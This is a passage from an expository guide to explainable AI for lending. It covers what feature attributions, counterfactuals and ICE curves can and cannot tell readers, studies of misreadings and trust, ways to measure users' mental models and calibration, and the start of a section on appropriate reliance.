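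People with both kinds of knowledge may be hard to find. Simkute sees a gap opening between newcomers who understand AI but have little experience of the profession and veterans who know the profession but not AI, and recommends that experts and developers work together over a long period. A lender could do this on a small scale by having an analyst and an officer review refused applications together. The analyst could explain what −8 stands for, and the officer could judge whether it makes sense for this borrower. A similar combination of knowledge revealed how the pneumonia model handled asthma, but that is one case, and the professionals in the experiments worked alone.

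## Choosing an explanation that answers the reader's question

The designer of a chart or letter has to anticipate the reader's questions, because the reader can't ask it follow-up questions the way a loan officer can when reviewing a case with an analyst. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) advise researchers to state which specific questions people can answer with an explanation, instead of asking whether it counts as one. They compare explanations to statistics such as the p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if a hypothesis were true. People sometimes misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true, which is probably what they wanted to know.

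### Which explanation answers which question

The table shows what the loan applicant could learn from each of her three explanations. She has five open loans, and she scored 31 but needed 50. "Cannot tell" means the explanation does not contain the answer, even if she could guess it.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curve for open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What weighed most? | Payment rate, at −15 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
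| Did my open loans help or hurt? | Hurt, by 8 points compared with the average | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| What happens if I take out more loans? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | With eight loans, the score falls to 25 |
| What should I change to reach 50? | Cannot tell | Close three loans and have a longer credit history | Having two loans is not enough (42), but another input's curve might reach 50 |
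| Does this hold for other applicants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

An *out-of-scope inference* is a conclusion that the explanation cannot support, though it may still be true. For example, the applicant may be correct when she guesses from her −8 that fewer loans would help.

Xuan and colleagues asked much the same questions of their nine interviewees, who had no training in machine learning. For each explanation, they told the interviewees to use only the information in front of them.

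### Why −8 does not show what another loan would do

An attribution compares the applicant's record with the average. It does not show what would happen if she changed part of her record, but four of the nine interviewees thought it did. One reasoned that inputs with negative contributions must have low values, "and we need to increase them". An applicant who followed this reasoning would take out more loans, and with eight loans her score would drop from 31 to 25.

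The opposite rule, that a negative contribution means less is better, happens to work for this applicant but is not reliable either. Suppose that out of every 13 past applicants, ten had two open loans, two had five and one had eight. In an additive model, an input's contributions average zero across past applicants, as they do here:

$$10\times 3+2\times(-8)+1\times(-14)=0$$

Another model might give contributions of +1, −8 and +6, which also average zero. It might have learned this because the few past applicants with eight loans were landlords who always repaid.

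| Open loans | Contribution in the lender's model | Applicant's score | Contribution in the other model | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | +3 | 42 | +1 | 40 |
| Five | −8 | 31 | −8 | 31 |
| Eight | −14 | 25 | +6 | 45 |

If the models handle her other inputs the same way, both give her the same attributions of −15, −8 and +4. But three more loans would lower her score by 6 points under one model and raise it by 14 under the other.

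Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treats each input separately when the inputs do not interact. If the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as neural networks, someone who sees only the contributions cannot reliably do better than random guessing when judging whether raising an input raises the prediction.

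The same is true of guessing whether a small change in an input has any effect, so a contribution of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry criterion for a clinical trial had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

The theorem covers the worst case and may not apply to simple models. In a linear model, the applicant could work out the direction of the effect from her −8 if she also knew that five loans is more than average. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different inputs, which is how an analyst draws an ICE curve.

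### Why the counterfactual can omit the input that weighed most

The counterfactual leaves out the applicant's payment rate, which lowered her score the most, by 15 points. It mentions her credit history, which raised her score by 4 points and would have raised it by another 8 if it had been longer. If she reads the counterfactual as a list of what went wrong, she will overlook her late payments and think that her history counted against her.

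Seven of the nine interviewees assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Four also assumed that if an input had to go up, its current value must have lowered the score.

Another counterfactual, in which only the applicant's payment rate improves, is also correct. It shares no inputs with the first, so if she ranked inputs by whether they appeared in the counterfactual she received, her ranking would depend on which one the lender sent.

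A counterfactual also describes only one alternative record. Closing three loans would help, but closing all five might not, because a model could well give a lower score to someone with no loans, when there is less evidence of how that person repays.

### What one applicant's curve shows about another's

The ICE curve does not show how much the applicant's current loans affected her score. All nine interviewees tried to work that out from the shape of the curves. One said that the payment rate "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". But in the lender's additive model, the curve for open loans has the same shape for every applicant, even though open loans contribute +3 to the score of someone with two loans and −14 to the score of someone with eight.

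The height of the curve does not show whether an input helped or hurt either, although six interviewees read it that way. Suppose another lender used the same model, but all its past applicants had eight loans. The applicant's curve would still run through 42, 31 and 25, but her five loans would now contribute 31 − 25 = +6, because she has fewer loans than that lender's past applicants.

The applicant also can't tell from her own curve whether it holds for other people. It has the same shape for everyone only because the model is additive, which the curve doesn't show. Suppose the lender introduces an interaction, so that having several loans counts in favour of people who pay on time. The applicant pays late, so her curve stays the same, falling as the number of loans increases. With two, five and eight loans, a punctual applicant with the same credit history would have scored 61, 50 and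 44 under the old model but would score 61, 65 and 67 under the new one. Yet all nine interviewees assumed that the trends they saw for one applicant applied to others.

Interactions also make it unsafe to add up the effects from separate curves. Under the new model, the applicant's curve for payment rate shows that paying on time would raise her score from 31 to 65, a gain of 34. Her curve for open loans shows that closing three loans would add 11. Adding both gains to 31 gives 76, but if she did both she would score 61, which is less than the 65 she would get by paying on time and keeping the loans.

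Xuan and colleagues counted this kind of addition as a valid reading, and all nine interviewees relied on it. But it is exact only when the inputs do not interact, and the interviews used a neural network, which usually allows interactions. In a later online study, the researchers asked for a change to a single input, which avoids the problem.

### An input to the model may not be a cause in the world

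Closing three loans would raise the applicant's score because the model counts loans, but it might not make her more likely to repay. Perhaps people take out several loans when they are already short of money, and they miss payments because of that shortage. If she emptied her savings to close the loans, she could score higher and yet be less likely to repay.

One common misreading, according to Bordt and colleagues, is that explanations reveal real-world causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactuals encourage this belief. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, and read counterfactuals about nine factors. For example, the system would have predicted at least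 £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Another group saw only the prediction, and a control group heard nothing about AI.

All participants rated how well each factor predicted a higher salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt it. Those who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either other group, but they did not rate the factors as better predictors than people who had seen only the prediction. This suggests that the counterfactuals changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary rather than what correlates with it.

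The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn did not find it for education or job sector, which people already thought affected pay. They found the effect again in a second experiment with 271 people. They did not test attributions or ICE curves.

Even a change with a real effect usually changes other things too. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) let 15 people adjust age, weight and smoking status in a tool that estimates diabetes risk. When someone changed the weight, the tool kept cholesterol fixed, although losing weight may also change cholesterol. Ngai and colleagues warn that this can create combinations of inputs unlike any in the model's training data, for which its predictions may be unreliable. An ICE curve has the same weakness because it also holds the other inputs fixed.

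### How often readers go beyond what an explanation shows

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured out-of-scope inference among 200 crowdworkers in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from facts such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

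- a ranking of the inputs by their overall importance to the model
- a chart of how one prediction changes as two inputs vary
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, according to one counterfactual, a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants judged the statement that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven inputs, and the correct answer was "cannot infer".

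For statements about what the explanation showed, 85% of answers were correct with the two-input chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. For statements about what the explanation left open, people did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% of their answers were correct. They rated the two-input chart and the ranking easiest to understand, but they also read too much into these two more than the others.

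People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether their answers were correct. Those who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not when a statement concerned something the explanation showed, but less confident when it concerned something the explanation left open. The latter difference was significant for statements about the ranking and the model itself.

The answer format may partly explain this pattern. People chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Someone who never chose it would get those four wrong but could get half of the other four right by guessing. The better result for counterfactuals may also partly reflect confusion, since people who did not understand a counterfactual could have answered "cannot infer" to both statements about it.

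After their interviews, Xuan and colleagues ran an online study with similar questions about credit scores. Each of the 316 participants answered ten questions about two new applicants. Every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten questions. Most participants had first practised with a chatbot designed to prevent misreadings. The 54 people who saw attributions without the chatbot's help were right 67.6% of the time when the attribution contained the answer. Their overall accuracy was 49.3%, which implies that they were right only about 37% of the time when it did not. The group that saw ICE curves without the chatbot's help was right 40.1% of the time overall.

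A lender can write such items from the "cannot tell" cells of the question table. For example, it could show people only the counterfactual and ask which input lowered the applicant's score the most. It should mix these items with answerable ones, so nobody can do well by always choosing "cannot tell".

### Why trust is a poor sign of comprehension

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* shows why simply asking readers whether they trust the system would not work. The researchers trained a model on US census data to recommend loans, using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

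Of the study's 818 participants, 438 saw seven of this model's decisions explained with one of six displays. Four displays showed how much each input contributed. The other two were the ceteris-paribus profile, which consisted of ICE curves for one person, and Anchors, which gave an if-then rule with examples. Participants answered comprehension questions, judged whether the model was fair and rated their trust in it. The table gives the average scores.

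| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

To test comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision each way. As the question table shows, an ICE curve does not answer the last two questions, so the low comprehension score for the ceteris-paribus profile does not mean that people cannot read ICE curves. The researchers acknowledge that such profiles are not meant to show importance. When they added the contributions to the curves, comprehension rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and trust fell by about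 a quarter of one.

Across the six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers estimated that each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The effect of comprehension on trust through perceived bias is therefore

$$0.27\times(-2.35)\approx-0.63$$

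points of trust per point of comprehension. After allowing for perceived bias, the researchers found no significant effect of comprehension on trust.

These estimates are correlational, but two follow-up experiments changed trust while leaving comprehension almost the same. In one, participants saw either the biased model or a fairer one through the same kind of display, and those who saw the fairer model trusted it more. In the other, everyone saw the biased model, but a more complex display made people notice less bias and trust the model slightly more.

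Self-interest and prior beliefs affect trust too. Participants trusted the loan model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or to refuse them for good reason. In Ngai and colleagues' diabetes study, people became sceptical when the tool contradicted their expectations, for example when the predicted risk rose as weight fell. One participant said they would have trusted it more "if it did what I thought it was going to do".

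A lender that chose the display with the highest trust rating would pick the ceteris-paribus profile, whose readers noticed the least bias and scored second-lowest on comprehension. Low trust doesn't indicate comprehension either, because people who understand a good model have reason to trust it. Asking people how well they understood is only a little better, since their ratings of their own comprehension correlated with their test scores at 0.33.

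Users' perceptions of bias also don't always match a model's actual bias. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair should use a statistic designed to measure fairness. The approval rates of 24% and 1.4% show the problem more directly than any of the six displays.

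### How to choose

A lender can choose an explanation in five steps.

1. **Write down the reader's decision and the question behind it.** An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what to change. One who suspects a mistake in her file needs to know what lowered her score, and so does a loan officer deciding whether to override it.

2. **Find the explanation that contains the answer.** For what to change, this is a counterfactual, preferably with more than one option. For what raised or lowered the score, it is an attribution. For the effect of one input, it is an ICE curve. None of them is enough for a question about many people. A developer can plot curves for many applicants at once, and an auditor can compare approval rates.

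3. **Check that the answer will hold outside the model.** The applicant must be able to make the change, and making it should not alter another input for the worse. If the inputs interact, the lender should run the model on the whole set of changes instead of adding up their separate effects. The letter should promise a higher score, not a lower risk of default.

4. **Adapt the form to the reader's skills without changing the question.** For a reader who struggles with numbers, the lender can replace the contributions with a sentence such as "Your late payments lowered your score the most, followed by your open loans." For one who has trouble with charts, it can replace the curve with "With eight open loans, you would have scored 25."

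5. **Test the draft on questions it answers and questions it does not.** The lender should take both kinds from the question table.

There is little evidence for the fourth step. Bordt and colleagues argue that people need training in data science to work with SHAP, but no specialised knowledge to interpret a counterfactual. Yet in the 200-person study, Xuan and colleagues found that people correctly answered only 53% of questions about what a counterfactual showed, and rated counterfactuals harder to understand than the importance ranking.

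That study also tested how well participants read charts. Those who scored higher were no better at judging statements about what an explanation left open, and slightly worse at judging statements about what it showed. Two of the four explanations were not charts, so this result does not rule out that chart-reading skill helps people understand ICE curves. More educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement.

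A lender should be wary of replacing the right explanation with one that readers find easier. An applicant who wants to know what to change may find a bar chart of contributions clearer than a counterfactual, but she would have to guess from the chart what to change. If the lender keeps the counterfactual and trial readers wrongly conclude from it that her credit history lowered her score, the lender can add that her history counted in her favour and that a longer one would have helped more.

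## How explanations form a mental model, and how to measure it

The applicant may read only one explanation from the lender, but a loan officer sees scores and explanations every day. The officer uses them to build a mental model of what raises and lowers scores, what score the next applicant will get, and when the score is likely to be wrong.

### How one explanation shapes the next expectation

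Suppose a new officer thinks irregular income is the main reason people default. The officer expects self-employed applicants to get low scores, although employment is not one of the model's three inputs. A self-employed applicant scores 31, and the chart shows −15 for payment rate. The officer notices the −15, ignores the other two contributions and concludes that the model penalises irregular income, since people with irregular income often pay late. The officer predicts that the next self-employed applicant will also score below 50. That applicant has always paid on time and scores 61. The officer can revise the belief or dismiss the second applicant as an exception.

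In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue that people filter new information through their existing beliefs, which can make them resist evidence against those beliefs. They also argue that someone who works with an AI needs three mental models. In their framework, context about the data improves the person's model of the subject, explanations improve their model of how the AI processes information, and feedback on performance improves their model of where they and the AI each do better, so they know whose judgement to prefer. Holstein and Satzger derived this framework from existing theories and did not test it. If they are right, a chart of contributions alone will not be enough for the officer to learn when to doubt a score.

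Feedback on errors is also slow in lending. The officer sees the next applicant's score within seconds, but may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer can therefore learn to predict the model's scores long before learning to predict its errors.

### People first expect an AI to agree with them

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) expresses part of this process as a formula. The theory concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. It assumes that people first expect the AI to classify an image as they would. They then compare the saliency map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose map is most similar.

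Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $e$ is the saliency map and $c$ is a possible classification. $P(c\mid x)$ is how likely the person thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI chose $c$. $P(c\mid e,x)$ is how likely they think it is afterwards. The remaining term is how well the map fits that classification in the person's eyes:

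$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\,e^{-\lambda(1-\text{sim})}$$

In this second formula, the $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant, and "sim" is the similarity between the AI's map and the person's, from 0 to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the fit worsens as the maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to another.

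In one of the researchers' examples, people who saw only the image tended to think that the AI had classified it as a toaster. After seeing the map, they correctly thought it had chosen a quill. With made-up numbers, suppose someone starts out 60% sure of "toaster" and 40% sure of "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill, and $\lambda$ is 3. The map then favours "quill" by a factor of $e^{3(0.8-0.3)}\approx4.5$, and the person's belief in "quill" becomes

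$$\frac{0.4\times4.5}{0.4\times4.5+0.6}=0.75$$

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 images and asked which of two labels a neural network had given each image. One label was always the true one. Of these people, 41 saw only the images, while 46 also saw saliency maps. Another 137 people drew their own maps by marking the regions that mattered for one of the labels.

Without saliency maps, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time. It was right on 30 of the 89 images, because the researchers deliberately included many mistakes. The maps raised the share of people's correct predictions by about 14 percentage points for images the network got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points for images it got right. On 33 images, people did worse with the map than without it.

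The theory's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86 across the images. Some of this fit comes from the starting expectations, which the researchers measured in the group without maps, but the full theory fitted the answers significantly better than the starting expectations alone.

The 73% figure could mean that people project their own judgement onto the AI, or only that they assume AI is usually right. Both would produce the same answers, because people find such images easy. Testing images that people themselves get wrong could separate the two explanations. The researchers also say the theory still needs testing on tables of data such as loan applications.

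### How people turn contributions into predictions

In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting how a model would classify cases from tables of data, such as wines, each with five attributes. In each session, they saw either feature attributions, importance scores or no explanation. The importance scores showed how much an attribute had supported the model's answer, but gave no direction.

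The researchers found four strategies and wrote a computer model of each. They then had 335 online participants predict an AI model's classifications and worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. The table shows how common each strategy was when people could see importance scores, with ranges covering three datasets.

| Strategy | What the person does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Works out which answer each attribute favours and adds up the scores | 37–39% |
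| Sensitive features | Ignores the explanation and watches a few attributes that seem to matter in every case | 22–35% |
| Salient features | Finds the attributes that matter most in this case and recalls past cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the importance scores and ignores the attributes' values | 3–7% |

Adding up the scores generally led to the most correct predictions, and ignoring the explanation led to the fewest. Among people who saw attributions, which show direction, everyone whose answers matched a strategy added up the contributions. Explanations that leave out direction seem to lead to more varied readings, including poor ones. The answers of 14.2% of participants looked most like random guessing.

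Most of the strategies depend on remembering earlier cases. In CoAX, a remembered case counts for more if it resembles the new one and if the person saw it recently. With the rate of forgetting that the researchers took from earlier work, its weight is

$$S=\frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $d$ is how different the two cases are, $\alpha$ is how much differences matter to this person, and $\Delta t$ is the time since they saw the earlier case. A case from four applications ago therefore counts half as much as an equally similar one from the last application. Suppose an officer remembers a refused applicant from four applications ago, with a similarity term of 0.8, and an approved applicant from the last application, with 0.3. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.3, so the officer would give a refusal a probability of 0.4/0.7, or 57%. People also forget cases altogether once the memory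 becomes too weak.

CoAX closely reproduced the participants' average accuracy and assigned higher probabilities to their individual answers than three standard machine-learning methods did. But on a measure that penalises adjustable parameters, it did worse than two of the three methods for people who saw attributions. The evidence that people reasoned this way is therefore weaker for attributions than the students' descriptions suggest. The participants were also fairly able readers, because the researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed questions about the interface.

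Anyone can predict the applicant's refusal by adding her contributions to the average score, without knowing much about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore also tested people with the explanations hidden. Those who had practised with attributions or importance scores still predicted better than those who had never seen an explanation, although the size of the difference varied by dataset. Only 32–65% of those who had practised with attributions kept adding up contributions from memory, and the rest went back to watching a few attributes.

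### What people revise when the AI's reasons differ from their own

A reader who disagrees with an explanation can change their mind about the AI, the subject or their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments on how people change their minds about their own ability, which involves *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. Before starting, some saw SHAP charts of how each input generally affected an AI's price predictions. All the agents estimated how often their own prediction would fall within 10% of the listing price. Those who had not seen the charts overestimated their success rate by 43.3 percentage points, and those who had seen them overestimated it by 29.3 points. The charts made people less confident, lowering their average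 estimate from 54.2% to 43.7%, but did not significantly improve their predictions.

In the second experiment, people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. Among the 152 participants in the analysis, the charts reduced the average overestimate from 11.8 points to 4.2. Participants' confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans that others had found hard to judge and by 3.6 points on easier ones. They therefore became somewhat better at telling which loans they were likely to misjudge, but also less confident about loans they could judge well.

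Confidence dropped mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not assign people to agree or disagree with the AI.

Seeing the charts did not help the estate agents guess the AI's price predictions or change their beliefs about how it weighed the apartments' features. They had become more realistic about themselves but had learned nothing measurable about the AI. Similarly, if a lender's officers became more modest after seeing explanations, the lender could not conclude that they understood the scoring model.

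*Knowing (Not) to Know* summarises a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues in which people who saw explanations of individual predictions changed their mental models only when the explanations confirmed what they already believed. The loan officer who singled out the −15 made the same kind of mistake. The paper suggests that charts of a model's overall behaviour may help people notice something they had overlooked.

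### Knowing what a system does and knowing how it works

A *functional* mental model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a *structural* one also covers how it works. An officer with a functional model of the scoring system knows that it approves applicants who reach 50 points. An officer with a structural model also knows that it adds up separate points for three inputs.

Kulesza and colleagues used this distinction in a 2012 study of a music recommender. They taught some users how it chose songs, and those users formed more accurate mental models and were more satisfied with its recommendations. The result suggested that structural knowledge was worth teaching.

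Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this idea with an AI writing assistant that suggested ways to continue a text. Their 48 participants, who knew little about such tools, had to write a cover letter with it. The researchers had the assistant insert a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half the participants had watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half had watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generated the suggestions and how the software filtered them.

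People who saw the longer video answered more questions about the mechanism correctly and found the assistant easier to use. However, their finished letters contained more errors per word, and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues had expected them to write better letters. Raters found no significant difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

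The researchers suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. Language background is another possible reason, since only 42% of the group that saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters. In their pilot study with eight people, by contrast, structural knowledge was associated with accepting fewer faulty suggestions.

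The content of structural knowledge also matters. The longer video explained where suggestions came from, but not why some of them contained mistakes. An officer who knows that the scoring model adds up points cannot tell from this which scores are wrong. The officer would benefit more from knowing that the model cannot distinguish a fruit grower who pays late every spring from someone who is running out of money.

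### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* and showed in 2002 that people consistently overestimated how well they understood everyday objects.

Chromik and colleagues tested for the same illusion in 2021 with people without a technical background. The participants read explanations of an AI's individual predictions and tried to work out how it behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that its charts may have worked in a similar way, by prompting overconfident people to spell out their reasoning and compare it with the AI's.

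*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) may also show the illusion. In the study, 200 crowdworkers studied 20 outputs from a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. They then predicted the labels for new sentences and rated their agreement with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The correlation between their ratings and their success at predicting was only 0.05.

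Different changes to the explanations affected the two measures. People found the program more predictable when it highlighted influential words than when it showed the same information as bars, but they did not predict its labels any better. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people predicted less accurately but found the program just as predictable.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had used coloured shapes with meaningless labels, so participants had no such knowledge to rely on, and their ratings did reflect how predictable the system was. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, an experienced loan officer may be especially prone to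 the illusion, because so much about a loan application looks familiar.

### Five ways to measure a mental model

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) recommends using more than one measure, because people who do well on one may do badly on another. It cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behaviour. In another study, people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

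**Predicting outputs.** The lender can show an officer a new application and ask what the model will decide. This is quick, but people can be right for the wrong reason. The officer who thinks the model penalises irregular income will correctly predict a refusal for any self-employed person who has paid very late. The lender should include cases where the mistaken belief gives a different answer, such as a self-employed applicant who always pays on time. Hoffman and colleagues advise asking people how confident they are and why they made each prediction. The lender should hide the contributions so that people can't just add them up, and include some questions whose right answer is "cannot tell".

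**Predicting errors.** An officer may know what the model will decide without knowing when it will be wrong. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of a model's errors through people's choices. In the study, 45 people received French recordings with English machine translations. For each sentence, they could keep the machine translation or give up points for a professional one. A separate AI then used the resulting passage to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer and lost 6 if they had left in a mistake that made the answer wrong.

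One group also saw likely errors highlighted. The AI answered 70.0% of this group's questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for people without help, but the group's average final score was lower, at 38.5 points against 46.9. They often replaced whatever the software had highlighted, which corrected mistakes but lost them points. A third group saw a transcript of the French and did better than the group without help on both measures, with 68.0% and 49.8 points. Each group had only 15 people, so these comparisons are tentative. Participants who knew little French did not clearly improve with practice, while the others did.

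Choices like these also depend on the cost of each option. Suppose a passage has four sentences and only one seems doubtful. Replacing it leaves a reward of 9 points. If the chance of a serious mistake is $p$, keeping it earns an average of

$$12(1-p)-6p=12-18p$$

points. This is less than 9 whenever $p$ is above 1/6. Someone who pays for a new translation may therefore think that the machine's version is probably fine. If the lender counted how often officers sent scores for a second review, it would face the same problem. It should also ask them how likely they think each score is to be wrong.

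The lender can ask an officer to draw a diagram of how the model reaches a score, or to explain it to a colleague. This can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to test, such as the idea that irregular income counts against people. Hoffman and colleagues describe scoring the result by breaking an expert's explanation into concepts and the relations between them, then calculating the percentage of these that the person included. Their expert explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts and seven relations.

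Such a percentage shows how complete someone's knowledge is, but not what false beliefs they hold. An officer could name all three inputs and still wrongly say that every loan subtracts 1.6 points. The scoring also takes a long time, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking only 10 to 12 people for detailed accounts. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. Having people explain a system can itself improve their understanding of it, so it makes sense to test their predictions first.

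**Testing specific abilities.** Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which researchers can observe more easily than what goes on in someone's head. They group these into six kinds. For the loan model, a lender could test them with tasks like these:

| Ability | Possible task |
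|---|---|
| Recognising | Say what the −8 beside open loans stands for |
| Assessing | Judge whether the score suits an applicant with seasonal income |
| Predicting | Say whether the model will approve a new applicant |
| Intervening | Change an application so that it reaches 50 |
| Explaining | Tell the applicant why she scored 31 |
| Designing | Suggest how to stop one hospital stay from lowering a score so much |

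Speith and colleagues stress that different people need different abilities. A test of the wrong abilities could fail an applicant who understands everything she needs to, or pass a developer who does not.

Hoffman and colleagues offer a seven-item questionnaire in which users rate their satisfaction with an explanation, including whether it has enough detail and is useful for their goals. They warn that someone can be satisfied while their understanding is patchy or wrong. Self-ratings may still be informative. When Schuff and colleagues accounted for trust and several other factors, people who rated the program as more predictable predicted its labels somewhat better. A lender can use such ratings alongside a test of understanding to find people who are confident but wrong, since they are unlikely to ask for help.

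### Checking calibration for each type of case

A *calibrated mental model* has expectations of success and failure that match the system's record for each type of case. An expectation that matches the overall record can still be far off for some types. Suppose an officer expects the lender's model to be right for 90% of applicants, whatever their job. But among past applicants whose outcome the lender knows, the model was right more often for salaried people than for the self-employed.

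| | Salaried | Self-employed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy the officer expects | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Gap | 5 points | 30 points | 2 points |

The actual overall accuracy is $0.8\times95+0.2\times60=88\%$, so the officer's overall expectation is only 2 points too high. To measure calibration by type, we take the size of the gap for each type, ignoring its direction, and weight it by how common the type is:

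$$0.8\times|90-95|+0.2\times|90-60|=4+6=10$$

The average gap is 10 points. In the overall figure, the officer's excessive doubt about salaried applicants cancels out much of their excessive confidence about self-employed ones.

Telling the officer the model's overall accuracy could make this worse. An officer who then expected 88% for everyone would have an overall gap of zero, but the average gap by type would rise to

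$$0.8\times|88-95|+0.2\times|88-60|=11.2$$

The average gap by type can also hide a large error. An officer who expects 95% accuracy for everyone is exactly right about salaried applicants but overestimates the model's accuracy for self-employed applicants by 35 points. Their average gap is only 7 points because the salaried group is large. The lender should therefore check the gap for each type as well as the average.

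To do this, it can ask officers how many out of 100 self-employed applicants the model would get right, then ask the same about salaried applicants. It also needs enough past cases to estimate the true figures. A random sample of 100 applicants would include only about 20 self-employed people, and an accuracy of 60% among 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 points. With 200 self-employed applicants, the margin falls to about 7 points.

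The choice of case types also matters. If most errors among the self-employed involve seasonal businesses, an officer who correctly expects 60% for the whole group still does not know which scores to doubt. Officers who know the trade can suggest how to divide the cases, and the lender can check their suggestions against its records.

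## Checking whether readers accept right advice and reject wrong advice

An officer may know that the lender's model is right for only 60% of self-employed applicants and still follow every score, because they have forty more applications to get through. So the lender also has to look at what officers do with the advice.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. An officer who follows every score accepts all the right advice but rejects none of the wrong advice.

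### Why accuracy alone hides the difference

Suppose a reader makes 100 decisions, each with two options, such as approve or refuse, and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them. The table compares the reader's decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% (64 of 80) | 90% (72 of 80) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% (10 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
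| Wrong advice rejected | 50% (10 of 20) | 25% (5 of 20) |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 5 = 77 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 30 points | 15 points |

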